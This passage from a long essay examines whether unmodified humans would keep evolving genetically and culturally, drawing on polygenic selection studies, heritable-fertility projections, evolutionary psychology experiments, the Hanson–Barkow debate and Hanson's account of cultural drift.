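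Icelanders' average genetic score for schooling fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. Kong and colleagues calculate that this would lower IQ by about 0.04 points per decade. But the score captures less than 4 percent of the variation in schooling. If all the relevant genes account for 30 percent, and the unmeasured ones follow the same trend, the loss would be 0.3 points per decade. Measured IQ rose by about 3 points per decade between 1932 and 1978, according to an analysis they cite. Many researchers attribute this rise, called the Flynn effect, to changes in how people live.

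The American evidence is similar. Beauchamp's *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States* studied people of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953, and estimated that selection was reducing schooling by about a month and a half per generation. A 2016 post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, *Natural selection reduces years of schooling among Americans*, called the result suggestive, but said someone would need to count the participants' grandchildren and that nobody was going to do that. *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans* (Hugh-Jones and Edwards, 2024) has since followed three generations in the same survey and found the same pattern in each. It estimated the loss at 0.6 IQ points per generation, as quoted in Stewart-Williams's *Natural Selection in Modern Humans*.

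Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui's *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (2022) tested 33 polygenic scores in 409,629 people from UK Biobank, a large medical database, and found selection on 23 of them. In general, scores that predict more education, higher earnings and better health also predict fewer children. The volunteers were not typical of the British public, and correcting for this increased the estimated effects by about half.

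Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain the pattern with the economics of having children. People who can earn more can afford more children, but they also give up more pay when they take time off to raise them. In their model, the second effect dominates among people with low incomes, while at higher incomes the two roughly cancel. The data mostly fit this model. Selection was strongest among poorer and less educated people and those living without a partner, and its direction reversed among women who first gave birth at 22 or later. The later American study only partly supported the theory. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that selection on education worked in opposite directions for men and women.

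If this account is even roughly right, selection against the education score depends on wages, childcare and the age at which people start families. These have changed a great deal within living memory and are very unlikely to stay the same for a thousand years. They could easily change enough to reverse the trend.

### What polygenic scores can get wrong

A polygenic score records associations, some of which have nothing to do with the trait's biology. Suppose northern Europeans are taller than southerners because they eat better, and they happen to carry some harmless variant more often. Researchers studying height would mistake the variant for a cause of tallness. If northerners later moved south, the variant would become more common there, and selection would appear to have favoured height. Before Akbari and colleagues corrected for ancestry, their height score appeared to have changed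 over time, with odds against chance of more than 10¹⁵⁸ to 1. After the correction, they found no significant change.

Family environment causes a similar problem. A variant that makes parents fond of books may lengthen their child's education even if the child didn't inherit it. Researchers can deal with this by comparing siblings, who share their parents and differ genetically only by chance. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* describes a study that made this comparison in twins from age seven to 26. The study, *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence, cognitive abilities*, explains that fraternal twins are especially useful because they are also the same age.

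Akbari's team repeated their schooling test with scores from family studies. They still found the ancient rise, but the evidence was much weaker, partly because such studies are small. Scores based on East Asian samples gave stronger support. European ancestry could hardly have distorted those scores, so the rise is probably real.

It is much less clear which trait rose. There are no intelligence test scores from the Bronze Age, and variants that keep people in school today must have done something else for herders. Akbari and colleagues note that these variants overlap heavily with ones that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism and changed the schooling score as a by-product. *Interpreting polygenic scores, polygenic adaptation, and human phenotypic differences*, an earlier review, advised caution about dramatic claims of selection between populations,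 since the well-established cases mostly involved diet, infectious disease and skin colour.

These faults matter less if the question is only whether people are still evolving. A variant becomes more common when its carriers have more children, whatever the variant does and whatever the reason they have more. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui make this point about their own results. The studies are therefore good evidence that the gene pool is changing, but rather poor evidence of how people's traits are changing. Nearly all of the modern studies also cover only people of European descent.

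### Whether heritable fertility will reverse population decline

As Bostrom argued, selection should eventually favour a stronger desire for children. Collins and Page applied the breeder's equation to fertility (the number of children per woman). The United Nations assumes that once a country's fertility has fallen, it will fluctuate around a long-term average. Collins and Page assume instead that people from large families inherit part of their parents' tendency to have many children. Estimates of the heritability of fertility in modern populations range from 0.2 to 0.4, and Collins and Page use 0.3.

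If women have two children on average and the number varies by chance, following a Poisson distribution, the average child comes from a family of three, because large families contain more of the children. S is therefore 3 − 2 = 1, and fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation. For Europe at the end of this century, Collins and Page project 2.46 children per woman, against 1.83 without heritability. They project a world population of 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion, with less than a 5 percent chance that it stops growing this century. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition* calls the idea highly plausible, though "permeated with strong assumptions".

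The model seems to overpredict the recovery in fertility. Under the Poisson assumption, S is always 1, however low fertility falls, so fertility in every rich country should have risen by 0.3 children per generation since its birth rate bottomed out. Collins and Richards (2012), in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, thought a lasting recovery had begun, but fertility in most rich countries fell again over the following decade.

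Inheritance can also be too weak to stop a decline. Suppose women in a high-fertility group average 1.3 daughters, but three in ten of those daughters choose small families. Each woman then has, on average, only 0.91 daughters who stay in the group, so it shrinks even though its members have more than enough children to replace themselves. Groups that have many children now may also have fewer later.

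Collins and Page concede that new ways of living could keep fertility low, since people also learn how many children to want from those around them. They reply that each new influence would have to work on people whose parents had large families despite all the earlier ones. This is a good reason to expect fertility to recover eventually, provided the relevant traits stay heritable.

But the decline may last a long time. *How Long Will Population Fall?*, on Overcoming Bias, contrasts Collins and Page with writers who warn that, heritability aside, fertility may keep falling far below replacement. If fertility settled at 1.4 children per woman and selection then added 0.1 per generation, it would take seven generations, or about two centuries, to return to 2.1, roughly the replacement level. By then, each generation would be little more than a fifth as large as the first.

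### How far people could change in a million years

At the Icelandic rate, the education score would fall by one standard deviation in a thousand years. The ancient schooling score rose about sixteen times more slowly, so selection as strong as Iceland's could cancel the whole ancient rise in about 600 years. This comparison is rough because the two scores are not identical. Selection that strong can't have continued in one direction for long in the past, and it may not in the future.

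Changes in how people live take effect much faster than genetic change. The Flynn effect raised IQ scores as much in a decade as genetic decline would lower them in a century, by Kong's higher estimate. Unmodified humans could change their form of government many times, and abandon and return to many moralities, before their genes changed noticeably.

A million years ago our ancestors belonged to a different species, and selection turned them into us without anyone deliberately altering genes. Over the next million years, it need not change us as much again. Sanjak, Sidorenko and Robinson (2018), in *Evidence of directional and stabilizing selection in contemporary humans*, report both types of selection, and if stabilising selection prevailed, people might stay much as they are for a very long time. The rulers would also influence the outcome, intentionally or not, because taxes, housing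 and childcare all affect who has children.

Nothing in this evidence suggests that the change would be towards greater intelligence. The ancient rise in the test score had largely stopped by about 2,000 years ago, and the modern trend is downward. Akbari and colleagues also looked for selection on variants associated with brain volume and found none. Unmodified humans would go on evolving, but there is little reason to expect this slow and changeable process to produce much more capable minds.

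## How far ancestral survival still shapes human psychology

People who never altered their brains would bring inherited fears, loyalties and ambitions to every decision about which other minds may exist. Evolutionary psychologists think many of these motives suit a world that has disappeared. On their account, natural selection gave our ancestors motives and emotions that usually led to survival and reproduction. Our ancestors didn't have to care about leaving descendants, as long as they liked ripe fruit, loved their children and worried about what the neighbours thought. People care about these things for their own sake, so they go on caring even where it no longer leads to more descendants.

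Hardly anyone disputes that evolution influenced the mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* describes a stronger and more controversial claim, that the mind is a set of specialised mechanisms that "ultimately trump any individual, cultural or societal differences". If that were true, we could predict a good deal about human governments in the distant future from the problems our ancestors faced.

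### Substitutes for natural selection

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) explains how motives could stand in for survival, using an idea from the psychologist Donald Campbell. Natural selection weeds out the habit of eating poisonous berries wastefully, by killing the animals that have it. An animal that dislikes bitter tastes spits a poisonous berry out and lives. Campbell called mechanisms like this dislike "vicarious selectors" because they substitute for natural selection, rejecting in advance what would otherwise kill the animal.

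The simplest selectors are very old. A bacterium changes direction when it senses less and less food around it. More recent selectors are more abstract and respond to events further ahead. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, but an animal that can imagine the pain will walk around the bush. In humans, feelings, beliefs and social norms guide behavior in a similar way over years or decades. Heylighen stresses that these selectors don't add up to a single score. Many of them evaluate a situation at once, and they can conflict, as when a hungry person is disgusted by the available food.

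A substitute is useful only while it correlates with what it stands for. Sweetness usually indicates energy, but some sweet fruit is poisonous. Heylighen compares this mismatch to schools that raise test scores without improving understanding. He thinks evolved selectors have fewer such loopholes because animals that systematically make the same mistake die out. But this correction takes many generations, and it works only if the mistake reduces the number of descendants. Someone whose diet kills them at 65 has usually finished having children, so selection against the diet is weak.

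### The ancestral environment

*Sense and Nonsense*, a survey of evolutionary approaches to behaviour, traces the phrase "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" to John Bowlby's 1969 work. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) defines this environment as a "statistical composite" of the conditions that shaped a trait, weighted by how often each occurred and how much it affected reproduction. On this definition it is not a place or a period, though many people picture it as the African savannah in the Stone Age. Every trait therefore has its own ancestral environment. The one for the eye is far older than the one for language, which goes back only as far as the beginnings of language.

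A trait can stop working when conditions change, even if the trait itself stays the same. This is called an evolutionary mismatch. As a simplified example, suppose that eating all the sugar you can find adds 2 points to your fitness on a day when food is scarce and subtracts 1 point on a day when it is plentiful. If food is scarce on 90 percent of days, the habit adds an average of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 points, and selection favours it. If food is plentiful on 90 percent of days, the same habit averages 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7 points. A mismatch arises only if conditions have changed in a way that matters to the trait. Our eyes still work well outdoors because sunlight is much the same as it was.

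In their student primer *Evolutionary Psychology*, Cosmides and Tooby (1993) put the idea more memorably: "our modern skulls house a stone age mind." They argued that our ancestors spent more than 99 percent of our species' history as foragers, and that natural selection can take tens of thousands of years to make even fairly simple changes. They also said our ancestors had foraged in this way for most of the past 10 million years. That figure is too high, since our line split from that of chimpanzees only about five to seven million years ago.

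Ancient DNA shows that selection continued after farming began, so the claim that evolution is slow needs some qualification. But most of the clearest recent changes involve immunity and diet, and many are in single variants. A new emotion would presumably require many genes to change together. Cosmides and Tooby also allowed for small exceptions, such as the ability of adults in herding societies to digest milk.

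### Snakes, flowers and guns

Cosmides and Tooby's best-known example is that people learn to fear snakes more easily than electric sockets, although sockets are more dangerous in most American communities. This is hard to test on people, because they have all heard frightening things about snakes. Cook and Mineka (1989) therefore used 22 laboratory-raised monkeys in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*.

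Experimenters filmed monkeys reacting with terror to a live snake and a large toy snake, then edited the film so that the same terror appeared to be a reaction either to a small toy snake or to artificial flowers. Other monkeys each watched one version over 12 sessions. Afterwards the experimenters put food behind a toy snake or some flowers and timed how long each monkey took to reach for it. Monkeys that had watched the snake version now hesitated and showed signs of fear, while those that had watched the flower version reached over the flowers as readily as before. In a second experiment, 20 monkeys watched similar films and learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit.

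The monkeys could learn about flowers, since in an earlier experiment they had learned that flowers signalled a reward about as quickly as they learned that snakes did. They were also not afraid of the toy snakes at the start, so they seem to have inherited a readiness to learn the fear, not the fear itself. This is some of the best evidence in the field, though the groups were small and some results from a second testing apparatus fell just short of statistical significance.

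*Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (Ohman and Mineka, 2001) went further and proposed that humans have an evolved fear module. In this account, ancient threats activate the module more readily than other things do, it works automatically, and conscious thought has little control over it. The human evidence is weaker than the monkey evidence. In a typical experiment, volunteers receive mild electric shocks while looking at pictures of snakes or flowers. The shocks then stop, and researchers measure the sweat on the volunteers' skin to see how long the fear lasts. A 2018 review by Fredrik Åhs and colleagues concluded that the results replicated poorly, because only 10 of 27 tests found that fear of snakes or spiders lasted significantly longer than fear of the comparison pictures.

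Del Giudice, in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, replied that counting successes is misleading when studies are too small. He left out results from the laboratory that first reported the effect and estimated that the effect accounts for only about 1 percent of the relevant variation. A typical study had 54 participants and a 27 to 54 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. If the chance were 37 percent, we would expect 10 successes in 27 tests, which is what Åhs's team found. Del Giudice saw signs of selective publication, but not enough to explain all the successes. He concluded that the effect is probably real but may be too weak to explain phobias.

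Experiments also contradict the module theory's prediction that ancient threats catch our attention faster than modern ones. When experimenters hid pictures of snakes and guns among pictures of flowers, mushrooms and toasters, people found the guns just as quickly, and some other experiments suggest that people react to modern threats faster. The theory further predicts that fear of snakes should resist reasoning more than fear of guns does, but both fears declined equally when experimenters told volunteers that they would get no more shocks. People seem to be good at noticing whatever they have learned is dangerous, and at most slightly better at noticing snakes.

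Fear of snakes is not universal either. A survey of 786 people for *Endogenous opioid system modulates proximal and distal threat signals* found that about a third had fairly little fear of snakes and another third had a lot. *Understanding animal fears* offers a different explanation of why some animals frighten people more than others. Perceived unpredictability accounted for 98 percent of the differences in how much people feared different animals, and perceived uncontrollability accounted for 94 percent. These figures overlap, and they may overstate the effect, since people could call an animal unpredictable because they already fear it. But if the explanation is even partly right, people may fear unpredictability in general, including in things their ancestors never met.

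### Relatives, food and fame

Favouring relatives is easier to explain than fearing snakes, since relatives share many of our genes. But people can't see genes, so they need some cue to recognise relatives. Tooby and Cosmides, following the anthropologist Edvard Westermarck, suggest that one cue is having lived closely together in early childhood. Living together at that age also dampens sexual interest, which would have reduced inbreeding among our ancestors.

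Israeli kibbutzim raised unrelated children together in small groups from infancy, which created an accidental test of whether people avoid mating with those they grew up with. In 1971 the anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined nearly 3,000 marriages among people from kibbutzim and found none between two people who had been together throughout their first six years, although nobody had forbidden such marriages. An evolved aversion to mating with siblings had apparently extended to unrelated children, with no evolutionary benefit to them.

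Another possible explanation is that children who grow up in a close group avoid romance for fear of disrupting it. In 2009 the sociologists Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people who had grown up in kibbutzim, and many remembered being attracted to members of their group. But independent evidence comes from Taiwan, where some families used to adopt infant girls and raise them with their future husbands. These marriages produced fewer children and more divorces than other arranged marriages, although everyone had expected the couples to marry. Growing up together therefore seems to affect behaviour, even if "aversion" is too strong a word for the effect.

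Appetite is perhaps the most familiar case of mismatch. In 2019 the physiologist Kevin Hall and his colleagues housed 20 adults in a clinic for four weeks. They offered them highly processed food for two weeks and unprocessed food for the other two, and let them eat as much as they liked. People ate about 500 kilocalories a day more on the processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, and they lost about as much on the unprocessed one. But Hall's team had matched the sugar and fat on offer in the two diets, so an ancient craving for them can't be the whole explanation.

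The evidence on status is less direct. In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Sanchez* (2016), the anthropologist Jerome Barkow argues that attention to high-status people helped our ancestors, and that mass media now direct this attention to celebrities. People therefore know a great deal about film stars and very little about local politicians, who affect their lives much more. This is plausible, but it explains a familiar fact and makes no prediction that could easily fail. In *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception (Ep. 35)*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen remarked that we did not evolve for a world in which 74-year-olds visit art museums. Hanson replied that evolution gave us responses to cues, and that nothing had prepared us for the specific cues of modern life. If so, people may still seek status, but how they seek it depends on what their society admires.

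Preference for one's own group has better experimental support. Around 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel divided schoolboys in Bristol into groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two painters they preferred. The boys did not know who else was in their group and could not gain anything themselves. They still gave more money to members of their own group, and some gave their group less than they could have in order to put it further ahead of the other group.

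In 2001 Robert Kurzban, working with Tooby and Cosmides, tested which groups people notice. He reasoned that our ancestors travelled on foot and so rarely met anyone of another race, but constantly needed to know who was allied with whom. Volunteers watched an argument between two racially mixed teams and then tried to remember who had said what. People tend to confuse speakers they have grouped together, so the volunteers' mistakes showed how they had grouped the speakers. When the teams wore different coloured shirts, the volunteers grouped speakers much more by team and less by race. This suggests that even if hostility to outsiders is old, people can change whom they count as outsiders within minutes.

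### What the critics say

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made the best-known criticism of such explanations in 1979. They complained that biologists invent a useful purpose for every trait and, if one story fails, invent another. Their main analogy was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces where arches meet below a dome. Any dome on arches leaves such spaces, but the mosaics in St Mark's fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces to hold the mosaics.

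Tooby and Cosmides accept that many traits are by-products. Surfers, for example, use the sense of balance that evolved for walking upright. Before calling a trait an adaptation, they require evidence that it solves an ancestral problem too precisely and economically to be a coincidence. They make a similar complaint themselves about biologists who explain behaviour by its present advantages. Such a biologist could always think of some reason why kibbutz children gained by avoiding each other, such as that strangers are easier to deceive.

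The failed prediction about guns shows that some evolutionary explanations can be tested. But Gould and Lewontin's complaint is a fair criticism of many others, including the account of celebrity, which is compatible with almost anything people might do.

The philosopher Subrena Smith argues in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2020) that to explain a modern psychological mechanism by ancestral selection, we would have to show that our ancestors had the same mechanism, that ours descends from theirs, and that it did the same job for them. Smith doubts that anyone can show this, because brains don't fossilise and a flexible brain might produce the same behaviour by learning.

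*Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020) replies that it would be odd if natural selection had shaped our bodies but had no effect on our behaviour, and cites parental care and concern for relatives. It also notes that Smith seems to accept evolutionary explanations of behaviour in general and to reject only an extreme school, which many biologists reject too.

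Comparing humans with other species can supply part of the match Smith asks for. If humans and rhesus monkeys both learn to fear snakes readily, their common ancestor probably did as well. The same reasoning applies to broad motives that many primates share, such as attachment to offspring and concern about rank, but not to mechanisms that only humans have. Smith's objection is much harder to answer for those.

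Culture also explains some behaviour that once looked innate. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich studied the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept the offer or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Students in rich countries usually offer 40 to 50 percent, which many researchers took as evidence of a universal sense of fairness. Henrich found that the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered 26 percent on average and almost never rejected an offer. When he and his colleagues ran the game in 15 small societies, average offers ranged from about 26 to 58 percent, and they tended to be closer to an even split where people traded more in markets.

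The usual reply is that learning itself evolved. Why Evolution Is True's *A defense of evolutionary psychology (mostly by Steve Pinker)* (2013) says natural selection almost certainly gave us our ability to learn language and children's tendency to defer to authority. Cosmides and Tooby suggest asking "which instincts caused the learning?" instead of whether instinct or learning caused a behaviour. This is a good answer to people who think culture replaced human nature, but it leaves much less basis for prediction. If evolution gave us a capacity to learn whatever norms surround us, those norms can change completely while the capacity stays the same.

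### Whether a very old civilisation would resemble its founders

In December 2014, Barkow and Hanson debated how long a species' origins continue to shape it, as part of a discussion in the online magazine Cato Unbound about sending messages to aliens. Barkow (2014), in *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology*, argued that we could guess at aliens' politics from their evolutionary past. If their ancestors had lived in competing bands, as ours did, they would probably be ethnocentric. If their ancestors had fought another intelligent species, they might automatically hate all other intelligent beings. If they couldn't recognise their own children, they would never have developed hereditary rank.

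Hanson replied in Cato Unbound (2014) that this might work for aliens a thousand years ahead of us, but not for those a million or a billion years ahead. A very old civilisation would have had time to adapt to its final environment, so its original environment would hardly matter. He expected such aliens to design their descendants deliberately instead of mixing genes at random, to be very patient, and to be friendly or hostile depending on which served their interests in each case.

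In Cato Unbound's *Evolution Won't Go Away*, Barkow replied that time alone changes nothing. A trait that works very well faces no pressure to change. Sharks, for example, have been around for 450 million years, and humans and chimpanzees still share their basic emotions after more than five million years apart. He bet that if our species exists in a million years, people's lives "will still revolve around sex and status". They might use technology to become healthier and better-looking, but he couldn't see why they would alter their core psychology and make their own children alien to them.

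The point about sharks needs correcting, because traits decay when selection stops maintaining them. Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* gives the example of fish in dark caves, which lose their sight over a few thousand years because eyes are useless there. Status seeking would therefore last a million years only under stabilising selection, where people who didn't care about status kept having fewer children. That may be so, but the past success of status seeking doesn't guarantee it.

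The evidence from great apes also supports Barkow less than he suggests. Chimpanzees and bonobos separated between one and two million years ago. Chimpanzees sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups, while bonobos from different groups often feed and travel together. The two species presumably have much the same basic emotions, but they differ in how they treat outsiders, which is the behaviour that matters most for politics.

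Hanson (2014) agreed that environmental change, not time, drives evolution, but he counted technology as part of the environment. He suggested that in a million years there may be no oceans, air or planets unless those turn out to be the best way to arrange the atoms. Barkow had argued that an advanced species can adapt its surroundings to itself. Hanson replied that selection would then favour whoever best used that power to survive and reproduce. Even an elected world government set up to control change would create a new contest, favouring creatures that were good at winning majorities. He argued that only "very broad and strong coordination" could stop selection.

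Hanson and Barkow disagree less about unmodified humans than they seem to. Hanson grants that sexual reproduction has been too slow to redesign human psychology much in the past 10,000 years. The fast change he expects depends on new ways of designing minds, which unmodified humans by definition don't use on themselves. He would expect redesigned minds to outcompete unmodified humans, so if unmodified humans still rule after a million years, something must have prevented this. Hanson allows for that case. He says a species that took complete control of evolution early on could keep its early character, which we could then predict from its origins, as Barkow wants to. Their actual disagreement is about how likely this is. Hanson thinks a species would probably change a great deal before it could coordinate that well.

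### Inherited motives in a lasting human government

If people gained such control while they were still much like us, fear of outsiders might not lead them to block new kinds of mind, though it seems the most obvious reason to do so. Experiments by Tajfel and Kurzban suggest that people divide the world into allies and rivals more than into familiar and unfamiliar kinds of being. Two rival factions might each welcome artificial minds that took their side, and fear the other faction's humans more than those minds. Preference for one's own group would then help new minds spread. It would lead to a general ban only if people saw humanity as one group and other minds as its rivals.

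Fear might depend more on whether people thought they could predict and control the new minds. If the findings about animals carry over to machines, which nobody has established, a docile superintelligence might frighten people less than an erratic machine of modest ability. Experience could also reduce the fear. *Fear inoculation among snake experts* found that people who often handle snakes fear them less than students do, and that people who have been bitten also fear them less. People who are terrified of snakes rarely choose to work with them, so experience may not be the cause. Still, if a government allowed a few harmless minds, its citizens might become willing to accept more.

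Attachment to the familiar would have the opposite effect, especially in parents. Barkow is probably right that few people want children who are alien to them. But he also says that people use biotechnology to make their children healthier and better competitors, and this could move people away from human nature in small steps. If each generation wanted children only slightly cleverer than itself, nobody would choose an alien child, but their descendants after a thousand generations might be very alien. A government that wanted to keep people unmodified would have to restrain parents' ambition as well as their curiosity.

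The desire for status could likewise help stop this evolution or keep it going. Rulers who enjoy being at the top have a strong reason to prevent anything from rising above them. But scientists, companies and competing countries gain prestige by creating impressive new minds. Which effect is stronger would depend on who held power and what their society admired.

A ruthless government could also change its subjects' motives through selective breeding, without any genetic engineering. Barkow imagined a species that let only conformists breed, until its members behaved properly almost by instinct and their society hardly changed. The breeder's equation suggests that this could happen quickly. If only the more conformist half of a population had children, the parents would be about 0.8 standard deviations above average. If the heritability of conformity were 0.3, which is only a guess, the next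 generation would be 0.24 standard deviations more conformist. After four generations of this, or about a century, the average would have risen by nearly one standard deviation.

This evidence is far from enough to predict what a government would do. The experiments measure monkeys' hesitation, sweating and small gifts of money, mostly over minutes or weeks, whereas a policy towards new minds would depend on laws, interests and arguments. People with much the same inherited motives have lived in forager bands, empires and democracies, and have both welcomed and persecuted strangers. Barkow himself says in Cato Unbound (2016) that "biology is destiny only if we ignore it", meaning that people who understand their inherited motives can take them into account.

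Conflicting motives would matter more the longer human rule lasted. Even if curiosity or ambition prevailed over fear and habit in only one generation in a thousand, that would be about 40 generations in a million years, and any of them might create minds that later generations could not get rid of. Inherited caution would therefore be a poor safeguard for a permanent ban. The ban would need institutions that could resist the wishes of some of the people living under them.

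## Whether culture still selects values

Even if people inherit a desire for status, they learn from one another whether to seek it by owning cattle, studying scripture or raising a large family. Selection can act on these learned values, but they can also change without it. Hanson now argues that selection has almost stopped acting on the values that whole societies share.

### Copying within groups and competition between them

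Children learn values from their parents, and later from friends, teachers and strangers. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, call the first route vertical transmission and the second horizontal diffusion. People tend to copy the majority. They also tend to copy successful people, often without knowing which habits led to the success. A boy who admires a footballer may copy his haircut and opinions as well as his training.

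Copying successful people is a form of selection within a culture. Selection also acts between cultures when one group grows faster than its neighbours, conquers them or attracts their people. In *Why Humans Survived and Smarter Species Didn't*, Joseph Henrich describes an expansion in Africa about 5,000 years ago that eliminated many hunter-gatherer groups. In *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation*, Galor suggests that people learned to cooperate in small groups as foragers, and that conflict and social hierarchy later extended this cooperation to large societies.

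The two kinds of selection can have opposite effects. Suppose two valleys have 1,000 people each, and 80 percent of people in the first valley believe in a duty to serve in the militia, compared with 20 percent in the second. Service takes time away from business, so the richest people in both valleys tend to be those who avoid it, and the young copy the rich. After a generation, the share of believers has fallen to 75 percent in the first valley and 17 percent in the second. But the first valley has used its stronger militia to take land, and it now has 1,500 people while the second has 500. Together they have 1,210 believers, so the share in the combined population has risen from 50 to about 60 percent even though it fell in each valley. If a common government had kept the peace and both populations had stayed the same size, the combined share would have fallen to 46 percent.

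Group selection requires groups to stay different from each other. Migration reduces their genetic differences. If two villages exchange a tenth of their people every generation, only about a tenth of the genetic difference between them is left after ten generations. Customs can survive migration because newcomers' children usually adopt the local ones. *Cultural commons and cultural evolution* (2010) explains that copying the majority keeps each group uniform and different groups distinct, which makes group selection more likely in culture than in biology. But when everyone shares a single environment, copying the majority is likely to make them all alike.

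### Hanson's cultural drift

Hanson (2025), in *Our Big Oops*, compares a culture to a car, which can stay on a bumpy road if it isn't going too fast and the driver reacts quickly enough. He thinks a culture stays suited to its conditions only if there is enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in the world and correct the culture's own drift.

Hanson worries about norms that individuals can't easily change by themselves. A firm can try new accounting software alone, and others will copy it if it saves money. Hanson agrees that such innovation is faster than ever. But a couple who want to marry at twenty and have five children live among people who expect them to study until twenty-five, and employers and landlords plan for people who do. Hanson compares such norms to the features that define a biological species, which are much harder to change than the features that vary within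 it. He thinks these norms improve mainly through competition among many societies with different norms.

He says the conditions for this were good three hundred years ago. The world changed slowly, with population doubling about every thousand years, or growing by less than 2 percent in a generation. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures existed, mostly independent and reluctant to change. War, famine and disease regularly destroyed cultures with bad norms, and their neighbours replaced them.

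The world economy now more than doubles in a generation. Nations have absorbed the peasant cultures, and Hanson thinks the elites of those nations have merged into a single "monoculture" that everyone else copies. Cultures rarely die now because of health, wealth and peace. People also admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with whether a society will last.

In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson suggests that errors also arise because people increasingly inherit abstract values instead of specific rituals, and abstractions are harder to copy. This shift is happening partly because specific rules go out of date too quickly. A child can learn a prayer word for word, but two children who watch the same film about courage may come away with different ideas of what courage is.

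If all this is right, the most widely shared norms are changing quickly and almost nothing corrects them. Hanson expects some of the changes to be random and others to lead back towards human nature. He described the second kind in 2010 posts collected in *Our Past*. Farming required hard work, obedience and sexual restraint, which did not come naturally to foragers, and fear of hunger and angry gods helped to enforce them. As industry made people rich, they went back to travel, leisure, promiscuity and a dislike of inequality. The main exceptions are schools and workplaces, where people accept being ranked and given orders because industry depends on it.

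### Falling birth rates and the groups that resist them

Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility. For the first time ever, humanity is probably having too few children to replace itself, according to IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026). Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, finds that the decline has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries.

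Hanson considers differences in birth rates the main selection pressure left on culture now that war and famine are so much weaker, though these differences take centuries to have much effect. He points to the Amish, a Protestant group that avoids much modern technology, and the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews. Both populations have been doubling about every twenty years. If current trends continue, he expects such groups to dominate the world within a few centuries, after a long decline in which innovation stops. They would then grow rich, peaceful and uniform, and their culture would start to drift too. In October 2026 Hanson wrote that "our civilizations may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find some way to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation.

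The EA Forum's *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* quotes figures of about 5,000 Amish in 1920 and 280,000 in 2013, a doubling roughly every sixteen years, although many leave. Even if the population doubled only every twenty years, it would grow from 280,000 to 8 billion in about 300 years. With six children per family, it would keep growing unless two thirds of the children left.

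To become most of humanity, the Amish would have to keep the same family size while growing 30,000-fold, and they could hardly go on living as farmers and craftsmen among richer neighbours once they were the majority. Hanson notes that Christians took over the Roman Empire by spending three centuries doubling as fast as the Amish do now, but the comparison doesn't help much because Christianity grew largely by converting adults, which the Amish rarely attempt. Its rise is better evidence that a value system can take over an empire through conversion, before its members' descendants outnumber everyone else's.

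The predicted end of innovation is also doubtful. Ivan Vendrov calls this prediction the weakest part of Hanson's argument in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a follow-up to his interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. Hanson relies on economic models in which fewer people have fewer ideas, but Charles Jones, who wrote one of the main papers, says its results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution, think universities and other research institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going but doubts that it will arrive in time, which Vendrov finds too pessimistic. Even if AI kept innovation going, that would not test people's shared norms in any new way.

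### Other explanations for the same changes

Falling fertility may be the only clear case of the problem. Hanson also suspects that rising mental illness, drug addiction, regulation and spending on medicine and education are maladaptive, but he doesn't show that societies with less of these leave more descendants. Even fertility may have fallen without any change in values. Fernández-Villaverde and his co-author Patrick Norrick attribute the fall to modern life, which makes it easier to have no children and more expensive to have a third. Parents who have always wanted as many children as they could comfortably raise will have fewer when each one costs more. Hanson could answer that a culture under strong selection would have adjusted its norms to the new costs. That is reasonable, but it would make falling fertility evidence that selection is weak, not that values have drifted.

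The decline in fertility also doesn't look like a random walk. If fertility were equally likely to rise or fall in each of twenty independent countries, the chance of it falling in all of them would be about one in a million. Either the countries aren't independent, as Hanson says, or something is pushing them all the same way. His idea of a return to forager habits could explain a shared direction, but "drift" is a misleading word for change that has one.

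Some of the change may itself be selection. A celibate priest has no children but can teach his creed to hundreds of other people's children. In the same way, if people with demanding careers and small families are the most admired, others will copy them, and their way of life will spread although it leaves fewer children. Whether it is succeeding depends, as with the duty of hospitality, on what counts as a descendant. It is one of the most successful ways of life in history if converts count, though it is failing if only births do.

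In *The sterile society*, Tan (2026) goes further and blames too much selection. Competitors end up pursuing convenient proxies for their goals, such as citations instead of good scholarship. Tan argues that modern technology has intensified this so much that popular culture, academic work and cities are becoming formulaic and losing the variety needed for future adaptation. Tan offers a perspective without a new test, but his account fits many parts of modern life better than Hanson's does. A song or a slogan can now face millions of competitors in a week. Hanson would probably agree, since he exempts whatever is easy to vary from his argument, but songs and slogans also spread opinions about marriage and children.

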